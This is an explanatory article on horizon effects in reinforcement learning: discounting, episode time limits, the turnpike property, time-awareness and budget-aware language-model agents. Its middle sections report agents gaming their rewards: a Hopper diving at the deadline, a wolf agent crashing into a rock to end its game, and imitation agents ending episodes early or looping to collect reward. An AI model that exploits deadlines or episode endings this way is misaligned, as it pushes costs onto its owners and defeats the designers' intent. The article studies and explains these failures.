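# Horizon effects in learning agents: time limits, truncated episodes and short evaluation windows

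## Episodes, rewards and what a horizon is

A horizon effect occurs when a decision-maker chooses a worse action because its costs fall beyond the period the decision-maker looks at, or beyond the period that counts towards its score. The term comes from computer chess, where early programs threw away pieces to delay a loss they could not prevent. A similar pattern can appear in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. These programs often practise in short runs with a fixed time limit, which can leave them with no reason to avoid damage that appears after the limit.

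### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state, chooses an action, and gets back a new state and a number called the reward. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions its motor commands, and the reward +1 for each parcel in the right bin and −10 for a collision. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. The designer's wishes affect training only through the reward, so if collisions carry no penalty, the agent isn't trained to avoid them.

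The quantity that training tries to increase is the return, which adds up all the rewards from the present step onwards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86 at the start, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent gains a little by reaching it sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

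The horizon is the span of future time whose rewards count towards what the agent is trained or asked to maximise. A discount factor therefore sets a soft horizon, since rewards beyond it still count, but for very little. By Murphy's rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent expected to run for about T steps. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. A penalty of 100 received ten seconds from now then lowers the return by only about 0.6.

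A time limit cuts harder. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write out the return for an agent that has only so many steps left. With n steps to go, it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

and there the sum stops. A penalty at step n + 1 has a weight of zero, however large it is. Because the sum is finite anyway, the designer can set γ to 1 and weigh every reward before the limit equally, although in practice many keep it below 1 to favour early rewards.

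The agent cannot know its return in advance, since most of the rewards have yet to arrive. Many algorithms therefore learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given state under the current policy. The basic way to learn one is the one-step temporal-difference update. It rests on a simple identity: the return from one state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the state that follows. So when the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm forms a target, r + γV(s′), and shifts its old estimate V(s) a small fraction α of the way towards it:

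V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the warehouse robot's value estimate is 5 for the aisle it stands in and 8 for the loading bay next door. It moves to the bay and receives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The old estimate was 3.2 below the target, so the new one is 5 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 5.32. The target combines one step of real experience with an estimate of what follows. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Over many updates, the effect of a good or bad event spreads backwards, first to the estimate for the state just before it and then to the estimates for the states that lead there.

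If no further reward is possible after the last step of a run, the target for that step is r alone. If the robot's move into the loading bay had finished its task for good, the target would have been 1 instead of 8.2, and the estimate for the aisle would have dropped to 4.6. The same move with the same reward therefore raises the estimate if the algorithm treats the run as continuing and lowers it if the algorithm treats the run as over.

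### Why training comes in episodes

Researchers usually divide an agent's experience into episodes. Each episode begins with a reset, which puts the environment in a starting state, and the agent then acts step by step until the episode ends. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software library for such experiments, whose two basic commands are "reset" and "step".

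Some tasks have an end of their own, as a race does. Murphy mentions a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on what both sides say. Other tasks, such as keeping a robot on its feet, could go on for ever, and there the end comes from a clock that the researcher has set. (An end that belongs to the task is a termination, one imposed from outside a truncation, and algorithms ought to treat them differently.)

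Theory commonly lets an agent act indefinitely, but researchers have only finite time, as Towers and colleagues point out, so they impose time limits. Time limits can also make the agent's experience more varied. An agent stuck in one part of its environment gathers much the same experience for as long as the run lasts, and a reset puts it somewhere else. Pardo and colleagues argue that starting from very diverse states can keep training from settling on a policy that covers only a fraction of the situations the agent might meet.

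Current algorithms do seem to rely on timed resets. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that a common algorithm for controlling robots performed worse without them. Two changes restored performance: adding a normalisation step inside the network that estimates values, and adjusting the randomness of the agent's actions according to how well it performed. This suggests that timed resets are an aid to the learning algorithm rather than part of the task. Outside simulation, resets also take time, because a physical robot has to return to its starting position, and the agent can't influence anything while it does. The paper also found that the reward functions of some existing benchmark tasks can teach degenerate behaviour once episodes no longer end, which suggests that those rewards only made sense when episodes ended.

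According to *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, an episode boundary determines when the agent returns to a start, which experience the algorithm stores, and how it computes bootstrap targets. The paper describes these effects as far less studied than the design of policies or rewards. A researcher who adds a time limit only for variety may therefore also change the targets, and so the behaviour the agent learns.

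### Berliner's chess programs

Hans Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Chess programs of the time searched a limited number of moves ahead and then scored the resulting positions with a fixed formula. Berliner traced a class of unpredictable errors to the interaction between this formula and the rule for stopping the search. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells his best-known example, in which the program plays White and Black's pawns are bound to win its bishop. The program searches three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side) and beyond that point follows only captures. It finds that retreating the bishop immediately loses it. If White first pushes a pawn to attack a knight, however, Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the three half-moves end with the bishop still on the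 board. Black could then trap the bishop with a quiet pawn advance, but the program never examines that move because it isn't a capture. The program therefore gives up the pawn. One move later the bishop is still threatened, and the program gives up a rook for a less valuable piece, which again delays the loss beyond the limit of its search.

### A search error and a short objective

The chess program is wrong by its own standard. It is meant to win the game, but it still loses the bishop later in that game, after also losing a pawn and a good part of a rook's value. The search was limited to three half-moves because computers were slow, not because the limit was part of the aim, and faster computers have made such blunders rarer. Friedel shows another position in which many machines of the early 1980s could spoil a won game by giving up four pawns, one after another, in a vain attempt to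 save a rook. Present-day programs find a forced mate there in a second or two.

A racing example from Towers and colleagues looks similar, but the agent in it has overlooked nothing. The agent has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible, and the episode ends at the finish line. Suppose it comes out of the last corner so fast that it would hit a wall just beyond the line. This does not matter within the task, because the episode ends before the crash. Braking would slow the agent down, and the task measures only time, so crossing the line at full speed is the best policy available. More training or a perfect model of the car would not teach it to brake. If anything, they would help it find the highest speed at which it can still reach the line.

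Pardo and colleagues point out that a time-limited agent's objective does not go beyond the limit, so the agent could learn to take more risks as the limit approaches. In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot that could observe its remaining time learned to dive forward at the end of a 300-step run, which would generally have led to a fall had the simulation continued.

The word "worse" in the definition of a horizon effect therefore has to be judged by some objective. For the chess program this is its own objective, but for the racing agent it has to be someone else's, such as that of an owner who wants the car back. If nobody cares what happens to the car after the race, the racing agent shows no horizon effect.

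The two cases therefore need different fixes. A deeper search, or a better estimate of the positions at its edge, reduces the chess program's error. The racing agent will brake only if its scoring changes, because a stronger optimiser would follow the short objective more exactly. The cases can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, since learned policies are seldom perfect and a crash after the line could also come from too little training. One rough test is to add computing power or training. An error should tend to fade, while a correct response to a short objective should persist or become more pronounced.

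### The objective, the training episode and the evaluation window

People who build and test agents use "horizon" for several spans of time, which can differ. The horizon of the objective is how far ahead consequences matter to whoever set the task. The length of a training episode is how long the agent acts between one reset and the next. The evaluation window is the period over which someone measures the results, even if the effects continue afterwards. If an agent trains and is tested on ten-lap runs for a ten-lap race, all three are ten laps long.

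The objective, the training episodes and the evaluations have different lengths in the Infinite Cube Pusher, a simulated task that Pardo and colleagues built. The agent steers a ball around a walled floor and uses it to push a cube to a target. When the cube touches the target, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random place. The task has no final state, so the objective runs indefinitely. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. The evaluations lasted 1,000 steps, so that a good agent could reach several. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, Murphy's rule gives a soft horizon of about 100 steps, twice the length of a training episode and a tenth of the evaluation window.

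Confusing these numbers changes the task the agent is trained on. An algorithm that treats the 50-step limit as the end of the task gives no value to the positions of the ball and cube at step 50, although in the real task they determine how soon the agent reaches its next target. Pardo and colleagues call this a common mistake, and in their experiment an agent trained this way did far worse than one whose algorithm accounted for rewards after the limit.

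The choice of what to measure during the evaluation window also matters. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compares policies learned in unending tasks with policies learned in episodic versions of the same tasks, running each for 10,000 steps. The policies from the unending tasks collected reward at a higher rate but also needed more resets. On a simulated humanoid, with the soft actor-critic algorithm, they averaged about 215 resets, compared with about 2 for the policies from the episodic version. A likely explanation is that a fall in the episodic version loses the reward from the rest of the episode, whereas a fall in the unending version only interrupts the task. An evaluator who looked at reward rate would tend to favour the policies that fall more, while one who had to reset the robot by hand would favour the others. The 10,000-step window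 did not affect what either set of policies learned, because training had finished before the measurement began.

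## Why a fixed deadline makes late costs free

Suppose an action brings a benefit b at once and a cost c after a delay of d steps, and suppose c is larger than b, so that the action does more harm than good. The warehouse robot might save one minute by skipping the oil on a wheel, for instance, and lose five minutes later when the wheel jams. If the agent takes the action at step t of an episode that lasts T steps, the cost arrives at step t + d. The action therefore changes the undiscounted return by

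b − c, if t + d ≤ T

b, if t + d > T

With b = 1, c = 5, d = 10 and T = 100, the cost of using the action arrives in time to count up to step 90. Each use then lowers the score by 4, so a well-trained agent avoids it. From step 91, the cost arrives at step 101 or later, so each use adds 1 to the score. The best policy uses the action at each of the last ten steps, which adds 10 to the score and leaves 50 in later costs. An owner who keeps the robot after step 100 ends up 40 worse off than if the agent had never used the action.

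Raising the penalty from 5 to 5,000 would change nothing in those ten steps, because c does not appear in the second line. The delay and the episode length matter. With T = 20, the action raises the agent's total reward in half of the steps, and with T = 10 it does so at every step. Over 1,000 steps, an agent trained for a single long episode would take the harmful action 10 times. If the same steps were split into episodes of 100, it would take the action 100 times, and with episodes of 10 steps, 1,000 times.

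Besides ignoring a late cost (neglect), the agent can gain by postponing a cost until after the episode ends (deferral). Suppose a cost of 5 is due at step 95, and the agent can accept an earlier cost of 1 to postpone it by ten steps, past the end of the episode. The total cost rises from 5 to 6, but only the cost of 1 falls within the episode, so the score improves by 4. Berliner's chess program mistakenly did much the same when it gave up a pawn to push the loss of its bishop past the end of its search.

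### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues built a small task, the Last Moment problem, in which the best action depends only on how close the deadline is. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

The standard way to solve such a problem is backward induction, which starts at the last step, where nothing follows, and then works towards the beginning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to compute the best policy for a finite horizon, and the result is a separate rule for each step. Write V(A, n) for the best return from state A with n steps left, and V(B, n) for the return from state B. An agent in B loses 1 at each remaining step, so V(B, n) = −n. An agent in A can stay and face the same choice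 with one step fewer, or jump and take the losses:

V(A, n) = max{ V(A, n − 1), 1 + V(B, n − 1) } = max{ V(A, n − 1), 2 − n }

With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1, while staying still lets the agent earn 1 by jumping on the final step. The advantage of staying grows with the number of steps left.

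| Steps left | Return from jumping now | Return from staying, then acting as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | −8 | 1 |

The best policy is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. If the task continued forever and later losses counted in full, the agent should never jump.

State A looks the same at every step, and so do the rewards, yet the right action in it changes. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, states the general point. Even when the rules of a process stay constant, the best policy over a finite horizon can vary with time, whereas over an infinite horizon it does not. An agent has to know how much time is left in order to follow such a policy. (One that cannot see the clock can do no better in the Last Moment problem than stay in A throughout, unless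 the episode is a single step long.)

### Robots that dive at the finish

The diving robot in Pardo and colleagues' experiments, a simulated machine called the Hopper, learned the same policy in training. The Hopper earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright, and the simulator ends the run early if the robot's height drops below 0.7 metres. Pardo and colleagues call its dive at the end of a 300-step run a "photo finish".

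In the earlier example, b is the extra distance the robot gains by diving, c is all the reward it would have earned by staying on its feet, and the delay d is the time it takes to fall. The agent avoids falling in the middle of the run because it would lose the reward from the rest of the episode, but at step 299 there is almost no reward left to lose.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues encountered this problem while training a controller for a real four-legged robot (*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, 2022). In simulation, the robot had six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away, and it could observe the time left. They rewarded it for being near the target only during a short final period, which they set to one second. They write that if this period is too short, the policy learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. This does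 no damage in simulation, but a real robot would crash, since nobody resets it after six seconds.

They give no measurements for the shorter period, so it is unclear how often the dive appeared. Their remedy of scoring a full second makes sense, though, because a robot that lunges at a target presumably hits the ground within that time, so the fall happens during the episode and lowers the reward. A one-second episode would still not penalize damage that takes a minute to show.

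### How much of an episode a deadline distorts

In the example with b, c and d, the deadline spoils only ten of the hundred steps. Economists and control engineers call this pattern the turnpike property and have studied when it holds. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) recounts that Frank Ramsey and John von Neumann noticed it in models of economic growth in the 1920s and 1930s. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named it in the 1950s after the American term for a toll motorway. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes the original comparison, in which a driver with far enough to go always does best to join the motorway, even if this adds a few miles at either end. Similarly, the best plan over a long period moves to the most productive steady state, stays close to it for most of the time, and leaves it near the end.

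Grüne illustrates this with an investor who owns a company. An investment of x returns 5x^0.34 after one period, and the investor divides that return between consumption and the next investment to maximise the sum of the logarithms of consumption over T periods. In the best steady state, the investor puts in about 2.23 each period, receives 6.57 and consumes 4.34. Money left in the company has no value once the plan ends, so the investor consumes everything in the last period. Working backwards from there shows that the investor should reinvest about 34% of the return for most of a long plan, 33% with four periods left, 31% with three, 25% with two, and nothing in the last. Nearly all of the distortion falls in the final two or three periods, whether the plan covers 10 periods or 1,000.

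Another of Grüne's examples is closer to the diving robot. A controller has to keep a number between −2 and 2, but the number doubles at each step unless the controller acts to hold it back. Holding it near zero takes very little effort, so the best path stays there until near the end, when the controller switches off. If the number is 0.5 with two steps left, it doubles to 1 and then to 2, which is still within bounds. The run stops before the next step, which would take it out of bounds to 4.

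In Grüne's definition, a problem has the turnpike property if the time that the best path spends away from the steady state has an upper limit that does not depend on T. A problem has this property if the steady state can be reached from every starting point at a limited cost and the problem is "strictly dissipative", which means roughly that time spent away from the steady state carries a loss that grows with the distance. These losses add up for as long as the path stays away, while the gain from a favourable start or finish is limited, so the gain can't make up for a long absence. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) also treats a form of reachability as necessary. Trélat and Zuazua prove that for linear systems with quadratic costs, the deviation from the steady state shrinks exponentially with distance in time from either end. Their result for nonlinear systems is only local.

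*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) covers the setting used in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states and actions. When the objective discounts later rewards, there is a number K, independent of T, such that every action the deadline policy takes before the last K steps is also optimal in the endless task. The proof compares the error from cutting the future off with the smallest gap, in the endless task, between the value of a best action and that of an inferior one. The error shrinks as more steps remain, and once it is less than half the gap, an inferior action can no longer appear best. The distorted phase can therefore be long if two actions are nearly equal in the long run, or if the discount factor is close to 1.

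Without discounting, the theorem also requires that, as the horizon grows, one more step adds nearly the same amount to the best total from every state. This holds, for example, if the process might be in some particular state after a fixed number of steps, wherever it began and whatever the agent did. Piunovskiy shows that the turnpike property can fail when this condition does. The condition isn't necessary, however. The Last Moment problem violates it, since an agent in the trap loses 1 with each extra step and an agent in A loses nothing, but from A the deadline still changes only the final action.

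Where the turnpike property holds, the deadline affects a smaller share of steps in longer episodes. If K is 10, it affects at most a tenth of a 100-step episode and a thousandth of a 10,000-step one. But the amount of harm per episode stays the same, every new episode has its own ending, and a single step can wreck a robot. If consequences take longer to arrive than the episode lasts, K exceeds T and the theorem gives no guarantee about any step. A 100-step episode is therefore long for an agent that might fall over, but very short for one whose shortcuts cause trouble 1,000 steps later.

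### Discounting as a gradual horizon

A discount factor can produce a similar neglect of late costs without any deadline. In an endless task, the harmful action is worth b − γᵈc at the moment the agent takes it, so it pays whenever

γ < (b/c)^(1/d)

With a benefit b = 1, a cost c = 5 and a delay d = 10, the threshold for γ is about 0.85. At γ = 0.9, the later cost is discounted to 1.74, which is more than the benefit, so the agent doesn't take the action. At γ = 0.8, the cost is discounted to only 0.54, so the agent takes the action at every opportunity.

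Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, restate an old result that discounting by γ in an endless task gives the same expected return as no discounting in a task that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. At γ = 0.85, the task has about a 20% chance of lasting ten more steps. The agent then chooses between nothing and a certain reward of 1 followed by a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 5, and the two options have about the same expected return. A discounted agent therefore acts as though the task might end at any step, before a penalty ten steps away arrives.

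The average length of such a task is 1/(1 − γ) steps, in line with Murphy's rule of thumb. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls this the effective horizon. For a cost five times the benefit, the harmful action starts to pay when the effective horizon falls below roughly six-tenths of the delay:

| Delay before the cost | The action pays if γ is below | Effective horizon at that point |
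|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.851 | 7 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.984 | 63 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9984 | 622 steps |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which Pardo and colleagues used in many of their experiments, a penalty five times as large as the benefit no longer deters the agent if the penalty is more than about 160 steps away.

Under a deadline, the agent behaves well for most of a long episode and badly at the end. In an endless discounted task, an agent that finds the harmful action worthwhile once finds it worthwhile throughout, because the remaining time never shrinks. A larger penalty helps against discounting, though not against a deadline. In the ten-step example, raising the penalty c from 5 to 50 lowers the threshold for γ from 0.85 to 0.68, so an agent with γ = 0.8 stops taking the action.

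Discounting can also encourage delay within an episode. Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with small penalties for effort and collisions throughout each six-second run, and these penalties were larger when it walked. Their training algorithm needed a discount factor below 1 to remain stable, which made late penalties count less than early ones. The policy learned to stand still until the last moment and then run to the target, deferring penalties without pushing any past the end of the episode. Rudin and colleagues countered this with an extra penalty of 1 for each step on which the robot was nearly stationary and more than half a metre from the target.

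### Endings the agent can choose

So far the agent has had no control over when the episode ends, but in many tasks it can end the episode early by crashing or leaving. If each step carries a penalty and nothing after the end counts, stopping early avoids all the remaining penalties.

A game of wolves and sheep made this widely known in China. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter's summary of a Chinese news article, the wolf received 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found the wolves getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into the rock, which ended the game. Hitting the rock loses as many points as ten seconds of fruitless chasing. If a chase would take 20 seconds, the wolf scores better on average by chasing only when its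 chance of success is above 10%, and an untrained wolf's chance may well be lower.

One of the designers blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. Suicide was the best policy only for a wolf that hunted badly, because a skilled hunter would have earned more by catching sheep. That makes it a milder case than the Hopper's dive, which more training would only refine. A longer time limit would not have helped the wolf, though, because it would have increased the total penalty for staying in the game without a catch and so made the rock more attractive.

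Researchers have documented the pattern more carefully in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines a method in which a second network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. Early in training the network rarely makes this mistake, so in one common version of the method most steps earn a negative reward. The algorithm assigns zero reward to everything after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of trying to imitate the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias.

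Positive rewards create the opposite incentive. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task in which the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, for rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move collects the 0.3 twice. With γ = 0.99, its return is about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's direct route. They also trained a Hopper robot using a reward network that had learned nothing and gave every action the same positive reward. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright earned it more reward.

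A good score can therefore come from the way an algorithm treats endings. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that tests for this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in preference for short or long episodes does well on one and badly on the other. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the problem by learning a reward for the state after the end from the demonstrations, instead of assuming that state is worth zero. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, the agent with the always-positive reward failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the agent with a learned reward for the end state soon learned the task.

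## What changes when the agent can see the time left

The Hopper can time its dive only because its input includes the number of steps left. Many reinforcement learning agents observe a robot's joints or a position on a grid, but not the time left in the episode. Such an agent cannot time a dive, and it may also learn badly because its experience seems contradictory.

### State aliasing

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step of a 100-step episode and its state always looks the same. Without discounting, that state is worth 100 at the first step and 1 at the last. An agent that cannot see the time left has to give both moments the same value. Researchers call it state aliasing when states that differ in a way that matters look identical to the agent.

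The size of the error depends on the algorithm. Averaging the returns the agent received gives 50.5. The one-step temporal-difference update has a target of 1 plus its current estimate, v, at 99 steps out of 100, and a target of 1 at the last step. The estimate therefore settles where v = 1 + 0.99v, which gives v = 100. This is correct at the first step but 100 times too high at the last.

Pardo and colleagues explain that when an agent cannot see the time left, the time limit seems to end episodes at random, in any state. The apparent probability that a given state ends the episode depends on the agent's own behaviour. The starting state seems to end the episode once every T steps if the agent stays there throughout, but never if the agent always leaves it. The environment therefore appears to change whenever the policy does.

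Time-awareness removes the conflict by adding the remaining time to the agent's observations. The value function v(s, T − t) then takes the state s and the number of steps left, T − t, and estimates the expected return from s up to the time limit.

After the agent receives reward r and moves to state s′, the update target is

r, if the episode has ended for any reason

r + γv(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

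In the example, the estimate for one step left now has a target of 1, the estimate for two steps left has a target of 2, and so on up to 100. Pardo and colleagues saw the same difference on a simulated pole-balancing task. The time-aware agent quickly learned a value that fell as time ran out, while the agent without a clock slowly learned a constant value.

Pardo and colleagues credit Harada's *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997) with first demonstrating in reinforcement learning why time matters in time-limited tasks. Harada noted that a standard algorithm for endless tasks can solve a task with a deadline if time becomes part of the state, but objected that this wastes knowledge. If the rules of the environment never change, a single observed step could improve the estimates for many different amounts of remaining time. Pardo and colleagues don't reuse steps this way, so that they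 can cover tasks whose rewards or rules change with time.

### The Two-Goal Gridworld

Pardo and colleagues show how aliasing affects behaviour in a small grid with two goals. The goal in the top-right corner gives a reward of 50, and the one in the bottom-left gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal. The agents used Q-learning, a method that bootstraps, with γ = 0.99.

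The best policy is to walk to a goal if the agent can reach one in the time left, and otherwise to stay put. The time-aware agent learned this policy. The agent without a clock always set off for the closest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

The error spreads from cell to cell. A cell next to the 50 goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. In any cell further away, the agent might have one, two or three steps left. In two cases out of three the episode continues after the move and the algorithm bootstraps from the next cell, and in the third the move earns only its cost. Pardo and colleagues therefore give the learned value as

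v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ × the best neighbouring value) + ⅓(−1)

Applying this formula repeatedly along a path to the 50 goal, and ignoring the other goal, gives these values:

| Moves needed to reach the goal | True value with three steps left | Value learned without a clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.9 |

An agent four moves from the goal should stay where it is. Instead it walks towards a neighbouring cell because that cell has a value of 19.7, and it incurs the penalty for three moves without reaching the goal. The neighbouring cell has a high value because some episodes start there with three steps left, but an agent that has just walked into it has only two.

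Monte Carlo methods avoid this leak because they learn from the complete return of each episode instead of bootstrapping. No episode that starts four moves from the goal includes the 50, so the reward can't enter the average for starting there. That is enough in the gridworld, where the best action in each cell doesn't depend on the time left. But in the Last Moment problem, the right action in the same state changes at the final step, so an agent that can't see the time left can't represent the right policy, however accurate its averages are.

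### Overtaking when time is short

In Queue of Cars, another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a time-aware agent adjusts the risks it takes. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

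A car one slot from the exit should overtake if it has one step left, since overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying in the queue 50%. With two steps left, it should first stay in the queue and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Overtaking at once would succeed with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%. A car nine slots away with nine steps left has to advance on every step. Its chance of reaching the exit is about 13% if it always overtakes and 0.2% if it never does.

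The time-aware agent learned to choose actions based on both its position and the time left. Agents that could not see the time left settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous actions, which differed between training runs. The only penalty for a collision in this task is losing the chance to reach the exit, so an agent with little chance left has little reason to avoid collisions.

### Nineteen simulated control tasks

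Pardo and colleagues then compared agents that could see the remaining time with agents that could not, on 19 standard control tasks, mostly simulated robots. Both versions used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, with the same ten random seeds. The time-aware version received one extra number, the remaining time scaled to between −1 and 1. The time limit was 1,000 steps in every task but one, where it was 50.

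At γ = 0.99, the two versions often learned equally well at first, but then the one without a clock stopped improving, as happened with a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' progress. A robot that falls early never reaches the time limit. Once it learns to stay upright, it reaches the limit more and more often and starts getting inconsistent returns from similar states.

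At γ = 1, the agents without a clock often became unstable in training and their performance collapsed. Discounting had protected them by shrinking the difference between returns at different points in an episode. For a robot that earns 1 per step, the return at γ = 0.99 is 100 with 1,000 steps left and 95 with 300 left. At γ = 1, the two returns are 1,000 and 300, so confusing the two moments does far more damage.

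Agents that cannot see the time left still do well in many published experiments, and Pardo and colleagues offer several reasons. The limit may be so long that agents hardly ever reach it. The observations may contain clues to the time, such as the distance a robot has covered, or the same state may rarely occur at different times. A low discount factor also reduces the conflict. An agent with some memory of past observations can recover part of the missing information, and it could count its own steps if the limit never varies.

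### Real deadlines and training deadlines

If the deadline is a real part of the task, the agent should see it, because the best policy depends on it. But seeing it also lets the agent time neglect and deferral at the end of an episode more precisely. In the earlier example, where an action brings a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 5 ten steps later, an agent with a clock uses the action only in the last ten of 100 steps. All steps look alike to an agent without a clock, so it needs a single rule for the whole episode. The penalty arrives before the episode ends for 90 of the 100 steps, so the action loses 3.5 per use on average and the agent never takes it.

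Hiding the clock is not a reliable safeguard, though. In a 12-step episode, the penalty counts only if the agent takes the action in the first two steps, and the action gains about 0.17 per use on average. An agent without a clock therefore takes it at every step, while one with a clock would avoid it in the first two.

The Hopper experiments fit this account. The time-aware robot reliably learned to dive at the end of the episode, and the one without a clock did not. With γ = 1, the robot without a clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. If the time limit exists only for training and the robot is meant to keep walking, showing it the time left teaches it to dive as time runs out. Partial-episode bootstrapping, which values the last state as if the task went on, suits that case better.

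### Language models with a budget

Language-model agents carry out tasks by generating text and calling software tools over many turns. Their budget may be measured in turns, tool calls, seconds, or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Researchers can show an agent its remaining budget by including it in the text the model reads.

Seeing the time left can change the outcome considerably. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, with time passing at the speed of human speech. When the agents were told only the total time at the start, they closed 4% of deals (12 of 300). When each message also included the remaining time, they closed 32% (97 of 300), although the offers were worth almost the same. The same model, GPT-5.1, closed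 at least 98% of deals when the limit was a number of turns. This may be because an agent can count turns in its own transcript but has no comparable record of the seconds.

Not knowing the time left only partly explains how agents behave under time limits. In later tests, Sehgal and colleagues found that a verbal cue of urgency could work better than a numerical countdown. Telling the agents to keep track of time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

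Some developers add the display without any training. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes *Budget Tracker*, a module that shows the agent its used and remaining tool calls in each round. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) write in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that such reports can help large models when combined with methods for planning and checking. They tested smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which were shown their total and remaining budget at every turn. On tasks that required operating everyday apps through code, the untrained models succeeded within a 36-step budget only 19% and 37% of the time, respectively.

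Lamb and colleagues then trained the models in several ways. A model rewarded only for completing the task spent about the same whatever budget it saw, which makes sense because going over budget did not lower its reward. Models that lost reward for overspending generally used fewer steps when the budget was small. They also made more app calls per step, averaging about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The model trained on task success alone made about one call per step throughout. Showing an agent the time left therefore changes its behaviour reliably only if its reward in training depended on staying within the limit.

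Training for time limits has a similar effect in *Timely Machine* (2026). An 8-billion-parameter model learned to check the remaining time with a tool, and it finished more tasks on time when the researchers cut the time budget by a quarter. Most of its on-time answers to easy mathematics problems were correct, but finishing on time did not give it a significant lead over other models on harder benchmarks.

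An agent also has to know how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five leading models in four environments, then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn either to estimate how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of the models' answers still treated the task as feasible after the model had used 60% of the budget. Stopping as soon as a model declared its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

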